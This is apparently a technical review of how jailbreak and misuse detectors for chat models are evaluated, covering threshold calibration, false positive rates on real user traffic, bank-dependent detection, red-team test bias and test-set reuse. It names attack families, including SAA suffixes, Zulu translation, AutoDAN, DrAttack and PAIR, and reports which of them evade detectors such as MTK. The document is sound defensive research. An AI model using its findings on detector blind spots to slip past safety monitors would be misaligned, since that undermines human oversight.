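| Classifier | Distinct scores | FPR, validation set | FPR, calibration set | Recall, validation set | Recall, calibration set |
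|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 1,176 | 0.8% | 0.6% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% | 0.1% | 88.7% | 56.4% |

The validation set contained 1,705 legitimate emails, so an observed rate of 1% would almost never occur by chance if the true rate were 4%. Ties are a more likely cause, because Claude used only 11 different scores and many emails share each one. If the 1% cutoff falls inside a group of legitimate emails with the same score, a rule that flags every email with that score will exceed 1%. The conformal rule includes ties when it counts how many legitimate emails score at least as high, so it doesn't flag the group. A developer could probably get most of this benefit on the validation set by counting ties the same way.

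Coarse scores also explain the sharp drop in GPT-4o's recall, because the next available threshold was much stricter than necessary. Averaging three runs with random variation gave 105 distinct scores and raised recall to 73.2%, at an FPR of 0.5%. For a judge model that returns whole-number scores, finer scores may matter more than a larger calibration set.

### What fastml and bioLeak can check

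fastml's guarded procedure stops if a fold's training part covers the whole dataset. It also rejects preprocessing instructions that refer to objects outside the analysis or contain their own data. An optional audit mode records common ways of reading files and using outside variables, though Korkmaz and colleagues warn that users can bypass many of these checks.

bioLeak concentrates on how the folds are formed. It can keep all the records from one subject, batch or study together, respect time order, or combine several of these constraints. After fitting, it looks for near-duplicates across the split, for features that predict the label suspiciously well, and for links between folds and batches. It also shuffles the labels to see whether performance falls to chance.

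These audits can suggest leakage but can't confirm it or rule it out. In simulations where the features carried real signal and nothing leaked, a fast version of the shuffling test still gave a significant result 84% of the time, because it responds to any predictive signal. In the cancer data, Korkmaz added a noisy copy of the outcome as a feature. The scan of single features scored it 0.54, below the alarm level of 0.9, although a joint test of all the features did raise an alarm. The simulations also provide little evidence about scaling, because the "peek normalization" condition adds a noisy copy of the label, a far more serious leak than a mean computed on all the rows.

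Neither package can detect preprocessing done before the data were loaded. If a researcher has already filled in missing values using the whole dataset, there is nothing left to impute, so refitting the imputation in each fold changes nothing. Scaling each site beforehand, as in the fastml simulation, would also go undetected. To check for such steps, a reader needs the raw data and the code that processed them. The saved fastml object isn't enough, because it stores the preprocessing from the final training split and not from the folds.

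bioLeak can likewise keep prompts from one template together only if a column records the template, and Korkmaz states that no audit can reconstruct an omitted grouping variable. The near-duplicate search may catch prompts that share most of their wording, but it would probably miss two differently worded prompts built on the same attack idea.

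## Thresholds and reference data carried from curated prompts to real users

Cross-validation that refits every step in each fold estimates performance on new prompts from the same collection. If that collection contains only carefully written instructions, so does every fold. A threshold that meets its target FPR in all five folds may then flag far too many prompts from real users.

The rate at which probes flag harmless text can vary widely between datasets. Fomin trained probes with each dataset held out in turn. At a threshold of 0.5, they flagged 0.4% of the prompts in Dolly, a collection of instructions written by employees of the software company Databricks, but 17.4% of a collection of Enron emails. The threshold wasn't fitted to any data, so leakage can't explain the difference. The threshold with the best F1 ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets.

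### Thresholds set on 200 Dolly prompts

Tehabsim and colleagues measured the effect for four jailbreak detectors that use a chat model's internal signals. MTK compares a prompt's representation at each layer of the model with those of stored harmless and malicious prompts. GradSafe compares gradients, which describe how training on a prompt would change the model's weights. HiddenDetect detects internal activity associated with refusals, and a linear probe learns to separate MTK's stored prompts. The team also tested windowed perplexity, a simpler method that uses only the text and flags passages to which a language model assigns low probability. They ran all five on Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna, using twelve families of attack prompts.

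The team set each threshold so that 5% of 200 Dolly prompts scored above it. On Llama 2, MTK's false positive rate on other Dolly prompts stayed close to 5%. ToxicChat contains prompts that real users sent to a chatbot. The table gives the share of 500 harmless ToxicChat prompts that the same thresholds flagged.

| Detector | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
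| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

On WildChat, another collection of real conversations, 19 of the 20 combinations exceeded 5%. Removing prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak changed little.

Chance could explain some of the excess. By the Beta result, a threshold with ten of 200 harmless prompts above it has an expected FPR of 11/201, or 5.5%, and the true rate lies between about 3.1% and 8.3% in 90% of cases. Testing on only 500 prompts adds sampling error. With both sources of error, there is a 5% chance of observing an FPR of about 9% or more, and Tehabsim and colleagues also use 9% as their limit. Sixteen of the 20 results in the table exceed it, and most are still too high for chance to explain after the team corrects for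 multiple comparisons.

Fitting a threshold to 200 prompts should therefore overstate performance by about half a percentage point. MTK exceeded its target by 6.6 to 22.2 points, which is 14 to 47 times as much.

*Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision--Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026) shows how much the FPR can vary by chance alone for a detector of signals hidden in AI output. The researchers randomly split the same data 20 times, each time using 200 examples to set a threshold for a 5% FPR and 800 to test it. The FPR ranged from 2.4% to 8.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.82 points. The Beta result predicts about 1.8 points after adding the sampling error from the 800 test examples.

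MTK's excess FPR also comes from the kind of prompt in the calibration set, not the set's small size. When Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold on ToxicChat subsets of the same size as the Dolly set, the FPR stayed below the rate from the Dolly threshold.

One reason is that Dolly also supplies 300 of MTK's 800 stored harmless prompts, which the linear probe uses too. The team kept those exact prompts out of the calibration set, but other Dolly prompts still resemble them and score lower than real users' prompts, which lowers the threshold. This can't be the whole explanation, because windowed perplexity stores no prompts and its FPR also rose to between 12% and 17%.

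### Recalibrating on real prompts

Setting the threshold on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts brought MTK's false positive rate on 500 other ToxicChat prompts back to between 3.2% and 5.4%. It also reduced the share of attacks caught, averaged over the twelve families, from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama 2 and from 93.3% to 74.2% on Llama 3. Much of the earlier detection had depended on a threshold that also flagged ordinary users.

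MTK almost never catches some attack families at the new threshold, even though its AUROC on them is above 0.9. In the table, SAA adds a suffix to a jailbreak template, Zulu translates the request into Zulu, AutoDAN evolves jailbreak templates, DrAttack splits the request into parts, and PAIR has another language model repeatedly rewrite the request.

| Attack | Model | AUROC | Caught at the 5% threshold |
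|---|---|---|---|
| SAA | Llama 2 | 0.942 | 11.4% |
| SAA | Llama 3 | 0.918 | 0.2% |
| Zulu | Llama 2 | 0.902 | 3.4% |
| AutoDAN | Mistral | 0.925 | 10.8% |
| DrAttack | Mistral | 0.928 | 12.4% |
| PAIR | Llama 2 | 0.936 | 76.8% |

On Llama 2, MTK has a slightly higher AUROC for SAA than for PAIR, yet it catches far fewer SAA prompts than PAIR prompts. An example with scores for 100 harmless prompts and 100 prompts from each of two hypothetical attack families shows how this can happen.

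| Score | Harmless | Family A | Family B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 5 | 0 | 93 |
| Just below the threshold | 2 | 100 | 0 |
| Lower | 93 | 0 | 7 |

The detector's AUROC is 0.94 for both families if ties between prompts in the same row count as half, but it catches none of family A and 93% of family B. Lowering the threshold enough to flag two more harmless prompts would catch all of family A. In general, a detector that catches none of a family at an FPR of $\alpha$ can have an AUROC as high as $1-\alpha$ on that family, which is 0.95 at an FPR of 5% and 0.99 at 1%.

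SAA on Llama 2 is close to family A. Detection rises from 11.4% at an FPR of 5.4% to 100% at an FPR of 7.6%, so nearly nine in ten SAA prompts scored within a range that contained only 11 of the 500 harmless prompts. If both groups' scores followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.942 would imply about 72% detection at an FPR of 5%.

The released SAA prompts all contain the same request, so the team also combined the attack with 850 different requests. MTK caught 11.2% of these on Llama 2, 0.7% on Llama 3 and 1.8% on Vicuna. Without the suffix, it caught 93.5% on Llama 2 and 96.9% on Llama 3, but only 6.7% on Vicuna.

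The gaps also appear in detectors other than MTK. In 11 of the 16 combinations of an internal detector and a model, at least one family of 50 or more prompts had an AUROC of at least 0.85 but a detection rate below 20%. With a 1% target, no internal detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average. Windowed perplexity did worse on average but caught every SAA prompt on three of the four models, even at the 1% target. HiddenDetect failed differently on Llama 3. Its AUROC for SAA was 0.09, so most harmless prompts scored higher than the attacks and no reasonable threshold would help.

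*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) usefully separates three questions: whether there are enough calibration data to certify a threshold, whether any certified threshold catches enough to be useful, and whether the calibration data match the deployment data. MTK's Dolly thresholds failed because the data didn't match. Its ToxicChat thresholds were much better matched to real users but nearly useless against SAA on three of the four models.

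### Reference prompts as a fitted step

MTK's stored prompts are a fitted step too, because its scores depend on which prompts are in the bank. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, describe how it works. At each layer of the chat model, MTK ranks all 1,600 stored prompts by their distance from the new prompt, then averages the ranks of the $k = 10$ nearest harmless ones. If $m_j$ malicious prompts are nearer than the $j$-th nearest harmless prompt, this average is

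$$r = \frac{k+1}{2} + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} m_j.$$

The average rank of the ten nearest harmless prompts is 5.5 if the ten nearest prompts are all harmless, and 8.5 if the three nearest are malicious and the next ten are harmless. An anomaly detector trained on the averages of harmless prompts then flags a prompt whose averages across the layers are unusual.

An unusual pattern doesn't necessarily look malicious. Tehabsim and colleagues counted how many malicious prompts were closer to a given prompt than its nearest harmless neighbours were. On three of the four models, this count was lower for SAA prompts than for ordinary harmless prompts.

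The bank can also make a test easier if it contains prompts from the same dataset. Zhang and colleagues report that MTK flags only 2% of prompts from OR-Bench, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. But the bank contains 200 other OR-Bench prompts labelled harmless, so the result applies to new prompts from a dataset already in the bank. AdvBench, the source of the requests behind the jailbreaks, also appears in both the bank and the evaluation data, although Zhang and colleagues write that the two come from different datasets and that this rules out leakage.

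Tehabsim and colleagues tested how much the choice of bank matters by repeating the released evaluation with random seeds 0 to 49, plus the released seed when it fell outside that range. Average AUROC varied little, but detection of SAA on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%. The median was 30.3%, and the released seed gave 100%.

A seed determines the bank, the sample of attack prompts and the anomaly detector's random choices. To isolate the bank's effect, the team redrew only the bank and kept the other two fixed. Detection of SAA on Mistral still ranged from 0% to 100%. They caution that variation between banks did not consistently exceed the uncertainty from sampling prompts, so the bank isn't always the main source of variation.

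The released seeds did unusually well. By mean AUROC, the seed for Llama 2 ranked second of about 50, and those for Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna each ranked first. If the seeds had been chosen without regard to the results, the chance of ranks this high on all four models would be about one in three million. Tehabsim and colleagues draw no conclusion about why the developers used these seeds. Choosing a seed on separate validation data, as was done for the Gemini probes, would be legitimate. Whatever the reason, the released results are better than a developer should expect from a newly drawn bank.

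Zhang and colleagues' checks could not have revealed this sensitivity. They averaged three runs, but most of the standard deviations round to 0.000, so the runs probably shared a bank. They also varied the bank's size and sources but reported only AUROC. With 200, 800, 1,200 and 1,600 prompts of each kind, the average AUROC over three attacks was 0.838, 0.938, 0.912 and 0.906. The default of 800 scored highest, and its results also appear in the paper's main comparison. If the team chose 800 because it scored highest, they selected a setting on the reported data, as in Roth's experiments.

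### Replacing a third of one source

Random redraws can't show which change in a bank alters detection, so Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the 600 malicious prompts that came from PKU-SafeRLHF. In one version, the replacements were ordinary prompts from the same dataset. In the other, they resembled SAA attacks but did not overlap with the test prompts. The team retrained the anomaly detector and reset the 5% threshold each time. The table gives the share of attacks caught, averaged over three banks.

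| Model | SAA, original bank | SAA, ordinary replacements | SAA, SAA-like replacements | Other families, original bank | Other families, SAA-like replacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 4.0% | 0.0% | 70.6% | 61.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 100% | 78.5% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 43.8% | 35.7% | 32.4% | 47.2% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% | 0.9% | 100% | 56.3% | 49.2% |

Ordinary replacements hardly changed SAA detection on Llama 3 and Vicuna, while SAA-like ones raised it to 100%, so the content of the bank caused the change. But the SAA-like prompts lowered detection of the other eleven families on every model, and on Mistral they did not improve SAA detection. Using them also removes one of MTK's advantages, which is that it needs no examples of jailbreaks.

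Much smaller changes to the reference data can matter too. Three entries in PKU-SafeRLHF were formatting errors, and they often ranked among the stored prompts nearest to SAA attacks on Llama 2. Across 50 banks, SAA's AUROC rose with the number of these errors in the bank (rank correlation 0.83), and replacing them with ordinary malicious prompts lowered it. The errors mainly affected the ranking and do not explain the low detection at 5%.

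### Adapted detectors and attackers who don't adapt

The comparison between detectors is less reliable than the results for MTK. Tehabsim and colleagues ran MTK's released code and reproduced its scores, but that code lacks the step that set the thresholds for the main results. Zhang and colleagues say they used a fifth of their validation data for this step, which Tehabsim and colleagues had to approximate with separate ToxicChat prompts. They used the official version of GradSafe only on Llama 2, and an adaptation of HiddenDetect throughout. They warn against reading the results as a ranking.

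Some attack families are also small, with 19 to 44 prompts in each of three groups of persuasive rewrites. ToxicChat and WildChat represent only some kinds of real traffic. WildChat's "harmless" labels are automatic, so a few of those prompts may deserve a flag, though many would have to be mislabeled to explain an FPR of 20%.

The attackers submit published prompts without trying to evade the detector, so attackers who adapt would probably get more prompts past it. Zhang and colleagues tested adaptive attacks, and MTK caught 76% of them on Llama 2 and 85% on Vicuna, with thresholds set on 200 Dolly prompts. In Tehabsim and colleagues' reconstruction, thresholds set this way flag about a quarter of harmless ToxicChat prompts on both models. MTK would probably catch fewer adaptive attacks if its thresholds flagged only 5% of harmless prompts from real users, but neither team measured this.

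### Other thresholds moved between datasets

Image classifiers have the same problem. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, Weng, Li and Martin (2026) set thresholds for seven models on the training images of the UnsafeBench benchmark, with a target FPR of 5%. Averaged over the models, the FPR was 5.4% to 6.0% on UnsafeBench's test images, depending on the scoring method, and 16.2% to 17.4% on a second benchmark, HoliSafe-Bench. Calibrating the scores as probabilities on labelled UnsafeBench data didn't lower the FPR on HoliSafe-Bench, which was then 17.4% to 19.5%. The task differed as well as the images, since HoliSafe-Bench pairs each image with a written request.

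*Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) reports the worst case. Thresholds carried unchanged from one dataset to another missed a 5% FPR target in 9 of 16 configurations for one model, with FPRs as high as 79%, and in 11 of 16 for another, with FPRs as high as 67%. Resetting the threshold on harmless examples from the new dataset met the target every time, but according to the paper, this result describes examples already observed and does not guarantee the FPR on future ones.

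New templates can have a similar effect. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, the calibrated threshold raised no alerts on 192 legitimate replies. On replies with new request templates and source formats, it flagged 15 of 192 (7.8%) from one model and 69 of 192 (35.9%) from another. If the calibration replies came from only 24 templates, the 95% confidence limit would allow alerts on up to 11.7% of new templates. Chance might therefore explain the first model's rate but not the second's. The stricter threshold also cut the real problems caught for the first model from 11 of 19 to 1.

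Real users also differ from one another. Tehabsim and colleagues found that thresholds set on ToxicChat or WildChat carried over imperfectly to the other collection, though better than thresholds set on Dolly did.

A threshold carried over to real users can also be too strict. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built a probe to detect help with cyberattacks in long AI agent sessions. They chose a threshold that flags at most 5% of deliberately difficult harmless sessions.

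| Harmless data | Flagged at the 5% setting | Flagged at the 1% setting |
|---|---|---|
| 3,217 ordinary coding sessions | 0.56% | 0.09% |
| 750 single requests about cybersecurity | 5.73% | 2.00% |

The 5% setting flagged 5.44% of new sessions from the original sources, a difference that chance could explain. For a company whose users mostly write ordinary code, the same setting flags only about a ninth of what the target allows, so a lower threshold would catch more attacks. At the 1% setting, the same probe flags single cybersecurity requests at twice its target rate. A single correction factor therefore can't adjust a threshold for every new population.

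A safety margin can absorb a modest shift. *CARE* (2026), a system that checks medical summaries for omissions, set thresholds intended to keep an error rate below 15%. The rate stayed within the limit in 19 of 20 transfers between datasets and was 15.5% in the other. The thresholds had left a margin by keeping errors well below 15% on their own datasets, but *CARE* calls the transferred thresholds inefficient and recommends recalibrating for each new setting. MTK would need a much larger margin, because its FPR on ToxicChat was 2.3 to 5.4 times the target. Raising the threshold just enough to meet the 5% target had already reduced its detection rates steeply.

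## When the evaluator cannot draw new samples

Refitting every step inside each fold gives a fair estimate only if the examples are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, so that a held-out prompt can stand in for a future one. The evaluator also needs the classifier's scores and permission to change its threshold. Safety evaluations often meet none of these conditions.

### Attacks made against one filter

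The harmful prompts in a red-team test come from people who react to the filter. Testers reword a prompt if the filter blocks it, and usually stop or reuse the wording if it gets through. Each attempt therefore depends on the filter's earlier decisions, which depend on the threshold.

Suppose testers make 500 attempts against a filter with a threshold of 0.5, and 40 pass. The developer looks up the scores of those 40 and finds that a threshold of 0.3 would have caught 30 of them. That 75% isn't the recall at 0.3, because the 40 include only attempts that passed at 0.5. For the same reason, recall at 0.5 on these 40 is zero.

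Counting all 500 attempts doesn't solve the problem. A threshold of 0.3 would have blocked 490 of them, or 98%, but people attacking that filter would have made and kept other attempts. A tester who stopped after a prompt scoring 0.4 got through would have carried on under the stricter threshold, and a later version might have scored 0.25. If ten of the 30 newly blocked attempts had led to a later success, 20 attacks would have passed instead of the ten predicted from the old scores.

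Cross-validation can't reveal this error because every fold contains attempts made against the 0.5 filter. The results may agree closely from fold to fold even though the attackers faced the wrong threshold. The harmless prompts are less of a problem, since ordinary users rarely write prompts to get past a filter. The developer can still use these prompts to estimate the false positive rate at 0.3, as long as they resemble real traffic.

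Building a test from one guard's failures also distorts comparisons between guards. Suppose guards A and B each miss 80 of 1,000 attacks, with 40 missed by both, so each has a recall of 92%. On a test built from the 80 attacks that A missed, A catches none and B catches half. A test built from B's failures would reverse the result.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured a similar effect on language tasks. They filtered the test sets for four tasks, removing the examples that simple classifiers built on one "adversary" model's internal representations usually got right, and tested 18 models on the rest. On one task, most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full test set, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary. Scores fell much further for models built on the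 same base as the adversary than for others, and the ranking of the models changed with the choice of adversary.

Test sets that people wrote to fool a particular model are closer to red-teaming. Their evidence on these supports the same conclusion but covers only two datasets. The filtering also kept a disproportionate number of examples on which human labellers disagreed. A collection of successful attacks may likewise contain many prompts that some people wouldn't call harmful.

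Attackers who adapt to a defence still often succeed, and Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their probes do not significantly reduce that success rate.

### Seeing only "blocked" or "allowed"

An outside evaluator often tests a product through the same interface as its users and sees only whether it blocked or allowed each prompt. Without scores, the evaluator can't calculate AUROC or choose another threshold. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) describes the underlying conflict between evaluators, who need access to the system but have a reason to keep their own test sets private, and developers, who want to protect their secrets.

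For the threshold, this lack of access does little harm. Suppose that the developer fixes a threshold $t$ before the evaluator collects $m$ fresh harmful prompts. The product blocks each prompt with probability $\text{TPR}(t)$, so

$$E\!\left[\frac{\text{number blocked}}{m}\right] = \text{TPR}(t).$$

If the developer chose the threshold before the test data existed, the threshold can't be fitted to noise in that data. Threshold selection therefore adds no optimism to the result, and the evaluator has nothing to refit. If the product blocks 340 of 400 independent harmful prompts, its estimated recall is 85%, with a 95% margin of error of about 3.5 points. Refitting would also evaluate the procedure for choosing thresholds, but the evaluator wants to know how well the product works at its current setting.

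The developer has to freeze the underlying language model as well as the threshold because, as with the Mistral probe, a model update can sharply raise the false positive rate even if the threshold stays the same. A hosted product can change during a test, so the evaluator should record the version and send the same few prompts at the beginning and end. If "blocked" also includes refusals by the chatbot itself, the result describes the whole product and not the classifier alone.

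The prompts also have to be new to the developer. If the evaluator uses a public benchmark, the developer may have chosen the threshold on it, and the evaluator cannot tell from the classifier's verdicts whether this happened.

Finally, the evaluator can introduce selection after the test by choosing which results to publish. Suppose a product's true block rate is 85% for each of eight attack families, and the evaluator tests 50 prompts from each. The lowest measured rate will average about 78%. An evaluator who publishes only that family's result makes the product look, on average, about seven percentage points worse than it is, even though the threshold did not change. Publishing all eight results, or naming the family of interest before the test, avoids this.

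### Five hundred prompts that count as ten

Fresh prompts may be few, or they may be so alike that they carry little information. Suppose that a test has $k$ templates with $m$ prompts each, or $n = km$ prompts in total. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of a single verdict, and $\rho$ the correlation between the verdicts on two prompts from the same template. The sum of the $m$ verdicts for one template has variance $m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2$. Adding up the $k$ templates and dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the measured recall:

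$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl[1 + (m-1)\rho\bigr].$$

A test with $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent prompts would have a variance of $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$. The two are equal when

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

With 500 prompts from five templates and a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is 500/(1 + 99 × 0.5), or about 10. If the measured recall is 80%, the usual 95% margin is 3.5 percentage points either way for 500 independent prompts, but about 25 points for an effective sample of 10.

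| Templates | Prompts per template | Total prompts | Effective sample at ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 9.9 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10.0 |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 91 |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 500 |

Writing more prompts from the same templates barely helps, because the effective sample size can never exceed $k/\rho$. Grouped folds stop the classifier from benefiting from templates it has seen, but they can't add templates. With only five templates, the estimate of the correlation will also be poor, so reporting recall for each template is safer than relying on a single interval.

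Red-team attempts can cluster by tester in the same way. If 20 testers make 25 attempts each and the correlation between attempts by the same tester is 0.2, the 500 attempts provide about as much information as 86 independent ones.

How much this matters depends on the claim. In its work on AI benchmark statistics, NIST distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on all similar items that the benchmark could have included. The filter's recall on those exact 500 prompts is 80%, however similar they are to one another. The 25-point margin applies to the claim that the filter would catch 80% of prompts from other templates.

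### Looking at the same test set again

A team that can't afford new prompts will probably reuse the old ones. For a classifier fixed in advance and $n$ independent test prompts, the chance that the measured rate is off by $\tau$ or more is at most

$$2e^{-2\tau^2 n}.$$

Setting this to 5% gives $\tau = \sqrt{\ln 40/(2n)}$, or about 6 points for 500 prompts. If the team fixes 100 classifiers or thresholds in advance and tests them all, the chance that at least one result is off by $\tau$ or more is at most 100 times as large. The margin that covers all 100 is $\sqrt{\ln 4000/(2n)}$, or about 9 points. The 99 extra tests add only about three points because the margin depends on the logarithm of the number of tests.

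This calculation fails if the team uses each result to design the next version. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains that the later versions are then no longer independent of the test set. Keeping the test prompts hidden doesn't prevent this, because the results contain information about the prompts.

The evaluator can restore a guarantee by counting every version that the team might have tested. Suppose the team learns from each look only whether the new version beat the previous best. The first look has two possible outcomes, the first two together have four, and so on, which makes $2^{100} - 1$ possible versions over 100 looks. Using that number instead of 100 raises the margin to 27 points. If no more than three of the looks show an improvement, the number of possible versions is only about 4.1 million, and the margin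 falls to 14 points. Dwork and colleagues use this kind of counting for an algorithm that answers yes-or-no questions about a test set and stops after a fixed number of "yes" answers. These margins are worst cases, and a typical error would be much smaller.

Their simulation shows how large the error can be. They generated 10,000 training rows and 10,000 test rows, each with 10,000 random features and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. A simulated analyst kept the features that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then classified rows by a vote of the 500 strongest. This classifier scored 63% on the test set because each feature matched the test labels slightly better than chance by coincidence, and the vote combined these small advantages.

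To prevent this, Dwork and colleagues proposed a reusable holdout, a test set that the analyst can query only through an algorithm called Thresholdout.

1. The analyst asks for the accuracy of a classifier, and Thresholdout calculates it on both the training set and the test set.
2. If the two differ by less than a limit, such as four points plus some random noise, Thresholdout returns the training accuracy. The analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
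3. If they differ by more, it returns the test accuracy with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

With Thresholdout, the simulated analyst no longer overfitted to the test set. When 20 of the features had a real relationship with the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

Thresholdout is a poor fit for a small safety test. A guard often scores much higher on its training prompts than on new ones, so almost every question would use up some of the budget. The proof still holds if the developer replaces the training accuracy with another estimate, such as one from a validation set, but that requires more labelled prompts. The formula in the proof also requires about 1.4 million test examples to answer 100 questions with an error of at most ten points and 95% confidence, even with a budget of one. Using a fresh set of 415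 prompts for every question would give the same guarantee with 41,500 prompts in total. Thresholdout needs less data than fresh sets only when the number of questions is very large. Dwork and colleagues used less noise in their simulation than the proof requires, and say that they didn't intend the proof's values for direct use.

*The Generic Holdout*, a 2018 proposal for testing hypotheses on reserved data, points out another limit of the reusable holdout: the number of bad hypotheses it can handle grows only with the square of the size of the test set.

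### How much reuse has mattered

Experience with popular benchmarks is more reassuring than the theory. According to *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), models ranked in nearly the same order on newly collected images as on ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs that thousands of papers had reused. In Kaggle's machine-learning competitions, public leaderboard rankings also predicted rankings on private test data well.

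Accuracy on the new ImageNet images was 11 to 14 points lower, and researchers disagree about why. Roth treats the drop as evidence that years of reuse had inflated the original results. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, attribute most of it to differences between the old and new images. The second explanation fits the stable rankings better, because overfitting to the old test set should have hurt heavily tuned models more than others.

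Fregonara and colleagues also measured how much tuning on test data inflates accuracy. They trained 36,000 models on two image benchmarks and three language tasks, trying 30 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, for each of 30 splits of the data. Choosing the settings on the test set instead of a validation set raised average accuracy by 0.1 to 2.8 points, depending on the model and task. When they checked the chosen settings for one image benchmark on another 2,000 images, the advantage was indistinguishable from noise.

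Tuning every model on the test set left the average ranking unchanged on three benchmarks and swapped one neighbouring pair on each of the other two. When only one model was tuned on the test set and its rivals on validation data, 18 of the 40 models overtook at least one rival. *ShieldGemma*'s results table is closer to the second case, because it reports some guards at their best threshold and others at a fixed one.

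The rankings were stable when averaged over 30 splits, but a real leaderboard usually has only one. Within a single split, tuning every model on the test set changed the order of 1.0 to 3.6 of the 28 model pairs on average. Fregonara and colleagues tested only random search, in which no trial depends on earlier results. A developer who reads the missed attacks and adjusts the guard to catch them could overfit much more.

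Safety tests also lack the protection that ImageNet gets from having many classes. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) describes earlier work showing that tasks with many classes limit the bias from reusing a test set. Learning that an answer is wrong leaves 999 possibilities on a task with a thousand classes, but reveals the correct label when the only options are harmful and harmless.

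Safety benchmarks often report several categories of harm, which may make reuse riskier. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, explain that a leaderboard with one score reveals little when developers respond only to new best scores. With many criteria, such as categories of harm, far more submissions can be the best on at least one. They prove that if the number of criteria is fixed, the test set needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. If the number of criteria grows with that logarithm, the test set may have to grow with the square root of the number of submissions.

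They then attacked four language model benchmarks. Their program submitted thousands of random rules for sending each question to one of two models, kept those that got favourable feedback, and combined them by majority vote.

| Feedback | Gap between reused and held-out scores | Ranked first on reused data but not on held-out data |
|---|---|---|
| New records in one overall score | 4.1 points | 49% of trials |
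| Task scores of every submission not beaten on all tasks | 8.4 points | 95% of trials |

The gaps are 90th percentiles, averaged over the four benchmarks. The attack used up to 32,768 submissions and was designed to overfit, so it shows what richer feedback makes possible but is weak evidence about ordinary development. No study here measures repeated use of a safety benchmark, and safety test sets are often much smaller than ImageNet's.

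### What each remedy costs

The remedies differ more in price than in difficulty.

| Remedy | Main cost | Problem it solves | Problem that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare the threshold in advance | Giving up the best-looking result | Threshold leakage | Reused prompts, and attacks made against an older filter |
| Report bounds | A weaker claim | False precision | Close rivals may be impossible to rank |
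| Open a sealed set once | Several hundred independent labelled prompts, good for one test | Threshold leakage and reuse | The attacks weren't aimed at this filter |
| Collect new attacks | Paying testers again after each important change | All of the above, and dependence on the old filter | Sampling error, and attacks invented later |

Declaring a threshold takes so little effort that there is rarely a good reason not to do it. It fits into the first step of *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, guidance that the British government's AI Security Institute published in February 2025. In that step, developers state what their safeguards must achieve, preferably with the attackers they have in mind and any assumptions. They could record the threshold and the highest acceptable false positive rate at the same time, before gathering any evidence.

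Bounds also need no new data. The developer with the 500 attempts can report that 8% of them passed at 0.5, that at least ten known prompts would pass at 0.3, and that nobody has measured recall at 0.3 against people attacking that setting. If a guard was one of 100 versions fixed in advance and catches 470 of 500 independent prompts from a reused test set, its measured recall is 94%, but the bound supports a recall of at least 85%. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), which builds on the UK guidance, warns that red-teaming results can be hard to connect to real decisions. A lower limit on recall is easier to use than a single estimate when the decision is whether risk stays below a stated level.

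A sealed set prevents both threshold leakage and reuse only if the evaluator opens it just once. Roth proposes a strict "assess once" rule and describes it as the reusable holdout with no reuse allowed. The rule is hard to follow when the product runs on the developer's servers, because after the first test the evaluator has to assume that the developer could have seen every prompt, unless the two sides have agreed on a way to keep the prompts private.

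The US government is building a programme of this kind. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation Overview & Road Map v1.0* describes tests that could eventually cover hundreds of tasks and datasets, with security for sensitive data. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that models have no advance access to the test data and that the first tests are for models that process images and text. These first tests do not cover safeguards. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI evaluation, also leaves safeguard and red-team testing out of its scope.

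Measuring how a changed filter performs against people who are trying to beat it requires newly collected attacks. Collecting them is the most expensive remedy, and the results go out of date. UK AISI recommends regular reassessment because new jailbreaks appear after deployment, and asks developers to involve third parties in gathering or reviewing the evidence.

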